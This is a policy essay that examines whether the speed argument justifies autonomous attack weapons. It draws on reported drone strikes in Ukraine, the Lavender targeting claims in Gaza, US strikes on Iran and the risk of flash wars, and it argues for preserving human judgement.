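Navies first used the argument from speed to justify automatic fire against missiles seconds away from their ships. Some officers, officials and drone makers now apply it to weapons that would search for soldiers, vehicles or buildings and attack them without waiting for a person to decide. The argument is much weaker for these weapons, because an attacker usually has more time than a defender, the judgement is harder, and a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

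### The case for automatic attack

Speed can also matter in attack, for example against mobile missile launchers like the Iraqi Scud launchers that escaped in 1991. Destroying a launcher before it fires may be easier than hitting the missile afterwards, and it also prevents the next launch. If a drone overhead must send its pictures to a headquarters and wait for an answer, the missile may be in the air before the answer comes. A drone that attacked any launcher it recognised would not lose that time.

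Armies that hunt each other's guns have a similar problem, because whichever side fires first may destroy the other's gun. If one side stops consulting a person about each shot, the other will be under pressure to do the same. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the New York Times that systems which attack by themselves would come next, followed by battles between AI-controlled drones. In a fight between two drones, one that had to wait 5 seconds for a person to approve each shot might well lose.

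The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 also acknowledges that speed might require completely autonomous systems. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) warns that commanders in a hard war may start to treat removing people from the process as a practical necessity even before any formal rule allows it.

### Testing the premises against attack

A ship under attack has until shortly before the missile hits to act, while an attacker has until the target moves out of reach. Suppose a drone finds a launcher that will stay put for 10 minutes. The drone needs 2 minutes to reach it and the equipment needs 20 seconds, so a person has 7 minutes and 40 seconds to decide. If the launcher will move after two and a half minutes, the person has only 10 seconds. If the target is a bridge or a headquarters building, the person may have days.

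The attacker seldom knows when a launcher will leave, so staff may assume it is about to go and hurry every time. But they can also keep a drone closer, follow the launcher to its next hiding place, or wait for it to come out again. A ship's crew, by contrast, must stop an incoming missile before it hits.

People also need more time to decide on most attacks than to identify an incoming missile. A ship's crew has to work out whether a fast, low object is a missile, but someone attacking a lorry has to work out whether the people in it are fighters, whether they are wounded or trying to surrender, and who else is on the road.

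Waiting is also usually less harmful for an attacker than for a defender. The exceptions are targets such as a launcher about to fire at a city or a gun already shelling troops, where waiting can be as harmful as it is for a ship defending itself.

The best case for automatic attack therefore closely resembles defence. If intelligence suggests an imminent launch, a commander might let a drone attack one distinctive type of missile launcher in an empty stretch of desert for the next 20 minutes. Few other objects there would look like a launcher, few civilians would be nearby, and a delay could lead to many deaths. Even so, the drone could mistake a fuel tanker for a launcher, and a launcher, unlike a missile, has a crew. If the drone searched for soldiers or ordinary lorries instead, most of the conditions that make automatic missile defence acceptable would be missing.

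The claim that the slower side loses is persuasive for air combat between drones, where the targets are machines. It is weaker for attacks on people and vehicles on the ground, where much of the delay comes from slow networks and long flights. An army can reduce those delays first and, as at Yuma, keep most of the time saved even if it gives the operator another minute to decide.

### Jamming and the shortage of operators

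People who defend automatic attack often cite jammed communications and a lack of operators along with speed. Neither of those two problems depends on how fast a person can think. An operator with ten minutes to decide still cannot direct the drone if jamming has cut the link to it.

| Reason | What the force lacks | What might help besides letting the weapon choose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time before the target escapes or does harm | A closer drone, a faster network, or a decision about a particular target before it appears |
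| Jamming | A link to the person who decides | Choosing the target before the link fails, or controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable |
| Shortage of operators | People to fly and watch the drones | Automatic flying, with one person approving targets for several drones |

Outlook India (2026) points out that a drone that resists jamming is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because it can navigate by camera and still need a person to choose what it hits. The article gives the example of interceptor drones that Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026. An operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, which the interceptor then completes by itself. Russia and Ukraine have both used this kind of final guidance at scale, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation.

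This works if the operator can see the target before the link fails, but not if the drone has to search an area where no signal can reach it. In that case the commander must let the drone choose the target, send a crew closer or give up the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that once jamming cuts off a drone, only what people put into it before launch still counts as human control. He adds that nobody may be able to check afterwards what the drone detected.

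The shortage of operators is a serious problem for Ukraine. Fedorov wants robots and drones to do as much of the fighting as possible to save soldiers' lives, and thinks that sensors, automatic gun turrets and drones could replace most infantry at the front. NV cites a Pentagon official as saying that Ukraine will make 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026. Most such drones need a pilot for the whole flight.

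Saving soldiers is a good reason to use machines, but remotely controlled machines save them too. Flying a drone takes much more of a person's time than approving a target. If ten drones could fly and search by themselves, one person could spend a minute on each drone's proposed target and finish in ten minutes. That would require a working link and drones that can stay in the air long enough to wait for approval, which small attack drones often cannot do.

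### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Drones that chose their own targets may have killed people for the first time around the middle of 2024. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. With their communications link cut, the drones used onboard AI to search for targets and attacked Russian soldiers with no human input in the final decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that at least two soldiers died.

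The account became public on 10 June 2026 and comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy had direct knowledge of the technology, but as a drone maker he also has a reason to present a test as a breakthrough. Independent evidence may be hard to find, since a drone without a link might leave no operator's log or video.

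Nothing in these accounts suggests that the soldiers were about to fire or get away, so there is no sign that the drones attacked automatically for the sake of speed. The most likely military purpose was to overcome jamming, because a drone that can attack without a radio link is useful wherever the enemy blocks radio signals. Automatic attack would also let a small crew send ten drones at once. But this was a test, and the crew may mainly have wanted to find out whether the drones worked.

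People did choose the area, and Kokhanovskyy said they knew that "everything will be dead" there after a launch. If reconnaissance had shown only Russian soldiers in the field a few minutes earlier, the commander had already made much of the judgement. But he could not know whether a medic would arrive or a soldier would put up his hands before the attack. The published accounts do not give the time between the last observation of the field and the attack, and they contain no indication that the drones could recognise a surrender.

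Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person. But according to Meduza, Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems that choose their own targets in Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 left more physical evidence. A small Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that nobody was controlling it.

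Meduza lists the experts' reasons. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It carried a camera but no antenna for an operator's signals. It contained a small Nvidia computer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the experts could examine the terrain images and the code. The code showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, probably including propane tanks.

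The missing antenna alone would not have shown that the drone chose its own target, because a drone can also follow a fixed route to fixed coordinates. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes this point and explains that the experts relied on the code. The one weakness in the evidence is that Ukrainians handled all of it. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

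Speed cannot explain this attack, because a petrol station does not drive away. The planners could have taken a week to choose a target.

Jamming explains part of the design. Another Russian drone, the V2U, compares live pictures with stored images of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence has examined it and thinks Russia wanted to depend less on satellite navigation, which Ukraine disrupts, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Jamming is also a good reason to build a drone that needs no operator's signal.

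But jamming did not force Russia to let the drone choose among propane tanks. The tanks stay in one place, so a planner with a recent photograph could have marked a particular one before launch. Software that recognises any propane tank saves that work, and planners can use the same program at many petrol stations. Russia sent these drones in waves, so it may plausibly also have wanted to save labour, though nobody outside the Russian armed forces can confirm this.

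The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there without reaching its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. A person who only approved the tank as a target would probably not have prevented the deaths. A pilot watching live video might have steered around the building, or turned away on seeing people.

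Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators did not intend these particular deaths, because they selected "a target category, not a victim". He thinks this makes it hard to hold anyone responsible under rules that depend on a person's intent. Other lawyers reply that whoever launches such a weapon remains responsible for it, including for taking precautions. The second view seems stronger in this case, because the operators had chosen a particular petrol station in a city, where anyone could foresee that people would be present in July. They need to explain that choice even if the drone selected the tank.

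### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Even when a person must approve each attack, the pace can leave little time for the judgement that approval is meant to provide. The best-known claim of this kind concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza in late 2023. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call reported on Lavender, software that intelligence staff used to find suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. One intelligence source said he normally gave each target about "20 seconds" before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was a man. The passage appears in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024).

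*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the other main claims, which are that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, that it at one point listed up to 37,000 people, and that intelligence staff knew it was right only about 90% of the time. All the sources are anonymous, and Meyer could not verify what they said.

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) denies that its software selects targets. On a page last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence. It says that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. In its reply to the Guardian, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about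 use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF also said that it uses no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but not directly over the 20 seconds. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny that figure. The IDF's page sets out who must check a target but gives no time for any of the checks. Elliott offers a plausible hypothesis that the IDF describes how its process is supposed to work, while the anonymous sources describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems.

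Elliott also cites the IDF's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and doubts that they could have reviewed so many properly. If ten lawyers had divided the targets among themselves, they would have had nearly 17 minutes for each one, which is short for a building full of people but far longer than 20 seconds. Some of the targets were probably on file before the war.

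Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, and that armed forces use shorter procedures when troops are in danger. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza at the time, and that 3,600 sites could hardly all have been active rocket launchers. Elliott's reply is convincing on the question of speed, because the urgency of striking rocket launchers doesn't justify hurrying decisions about other targets.

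If the claim about 20 seconds is true, the checks were short mostly because too few people were doing them. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. Checking each for 20 minutes takes about 12,300 hours, which 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in just over ten days. Most people on the list were of low rank, according to the sources, which means few of them would have posed a danger that had to be dealt with within ten days.

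Analysts could also have separated facts that change slowly from facts that change quickly. Whether a man belongs to Hamas seldom changes overnight, so an analyst can examine it long before any attack, but who is at home with him can change within minutes. Meyer reports that the IDF tended to bomb its targets at home, and that some of the software often gave wrong estimates of how many other people were in the building. A commander short of time should save the last minutes for checking who else is there.

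Checking that a target is a man would catch very few errors. If 90% accuracy means that one listed person in ten was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake, most of them probably men. People readily accept a machine's suggestions, and a reviewer with no other evidence would have little reason to object.

An army could show that its reviewers do more than this by publishing how often they reject a proposed target. If one proposal in ten is wrong and reviewers reject one in a hundred, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send targets back, but he doesn't say how often.

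### A thousand targets in a day

US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that AI helped achieve this pace. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had approved them in parallel that day, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

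They probably did not work that way, because the United States chose when to start and its staff could have approved many of the targets beforehand. Ten teams working 12 hours a day for 30 days would have had 3.6 hours for each of 1,000 targets. The number of strikes in a day is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people judged them. It would be more useful to know how many targets staff added after the war began and how long they spent on those, but the Pentagon has published neither figure.

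Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). That is a good reason to sort intelligence quickly, but it does not show that approval of an attack has to be quick as well.

Oliverio reported that witnesses at the Washington hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would keep people in charge of designating and attacking targets, while giving software more freedom to collect and sort intelligence. They accept that this causes delay but argue that the delay can make judgement more accurate, because only people can weigh whether harm to civilians would be excessive. The experiments on automation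 bias suggest that the delay helps only if the person has something to check and a way to check it.

### The school in Minab

In the opening hours of the same war, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them children. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported in March that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible. The forces had been attacking an Iranian base next door, which had once included the school building.

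No public finding has established that AI played a part. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Defence Secretary Hegseth whether AI, including the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has confirmed that it used AI tools in the campaign, but staff can use such tools for many jobs besides picking targets. An Iranian report, Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, quotes a US senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in any targeting in the war, though she wanted to know for certain. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for Congress to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

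No published finding has shown that haste caused the strike, either. The preliminary account suggests that somebody relied on old information about the building. If so, the mistake existed before the war began, and staff could have corrected it with a recent photograph in any of the preceding weeks. Haste might explain why nobody did, if planners had to prepare a long list of targets in a short time. To settle the matter, investigators would have to publish when the building was added to the target list, how old its latest picture was, who or what checked the listing against the picture, and how long the final review took.

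The case is a warning to both sides of the argument over AI. A person may have had plenty of time to consider this target and still wrongly approved it. Software might have caught the mistake, but not if it used the same old records.

### Flash war

Automatic attack could also start or escalate wars by accident. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). He compares it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and then largely recovered. An automatic five-second halt to trading in an important futures contract helped to end the fall. Scharre worries that rival armed forces have no equivalent of an exchange to halt their machines.

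Suppose two navies face each other, each with its weapons set to attack whatever attacks them, and one side's drone fires by mistake. An admiral on either side needs 15 minutes to learn what has happened and order a stop. If each response takes 20 minutes, the order arrives before the first one, but if each takes 20 seconds, the two sides will have exchanged 45 responses by then.

The example assumes that the machines on both sides are permitted to keep attacking. Without that permission, the exchange would end after the first mistake or pause until a person decided whether to continue. A cap on the number of engagements would have the same effect.

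In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz argues that much of the danger comes from what governments fear. A government that expects to lose a very fast war may give its weapons more freedom in advance, or strike first. It also cannot easily tell how much freedom the enemy has given its own weapons, since the difference may lie in software. But he thinks commanders' reluctance to use weapons they cannot control is a restraint. According to Small Wars Journal, if one side sends swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences, and rapid escalation between machines will become more likely.

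The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored this with a wargame, which Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a near-future confrontation in which all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. Some players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to de-escalate. For example, a ship may turn back to send such a signal, but a weapon that searches for ships might still treat it as a target.

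The game was exploratory and involved no real autonomous weapons. How the imaginary machines behaved depended on what the designers and players assumed about them. The game shows how an escalation could happen, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely one is. No flash war has happened, so there is no better evidence from experience.

### When speed gives people more time

Fast automatic defences can also calm a crisis by giving people more time to decide. A captain who trusts the ship's automatic gun can let an unknown aircraft come closer before deciding whether it is hostile. A government whose defences have just stopped three missiles can spend a day finding out who fired them, whereas one that has lost a city will be under pressure to retaliate at once. This argument is strongest for defences that shoot only at missiles. An automatic defence that hits an airliner could start a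 crisis, and a government that feels well defended may be more willing to attack.

Faster analysis can help in a similar way. If leaders have 30 minutes to respond to a warning and software cuts the analysis from 20 minutes to 5, they have 25 minutes to think instead of 10. They could use the extra time to check the warning against data from other sensors or to telephone the other side. But they could also attack 15 minutes sooner, and a force that judges itself by sensor-to-shooter time would be tempted to do so.

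Neither benefit requires weapons that attack by themselves. The gun gives the captain time because it can shoot down a missile if one comes, and the software gives leaders time because it finishes its work early and leaves the decision to them. A drone that strikes a launcher automatically may prevent a launch, but it also commits its government to an attack that nobody has reviewed, and the enemy's leaders must then decide how to respond.
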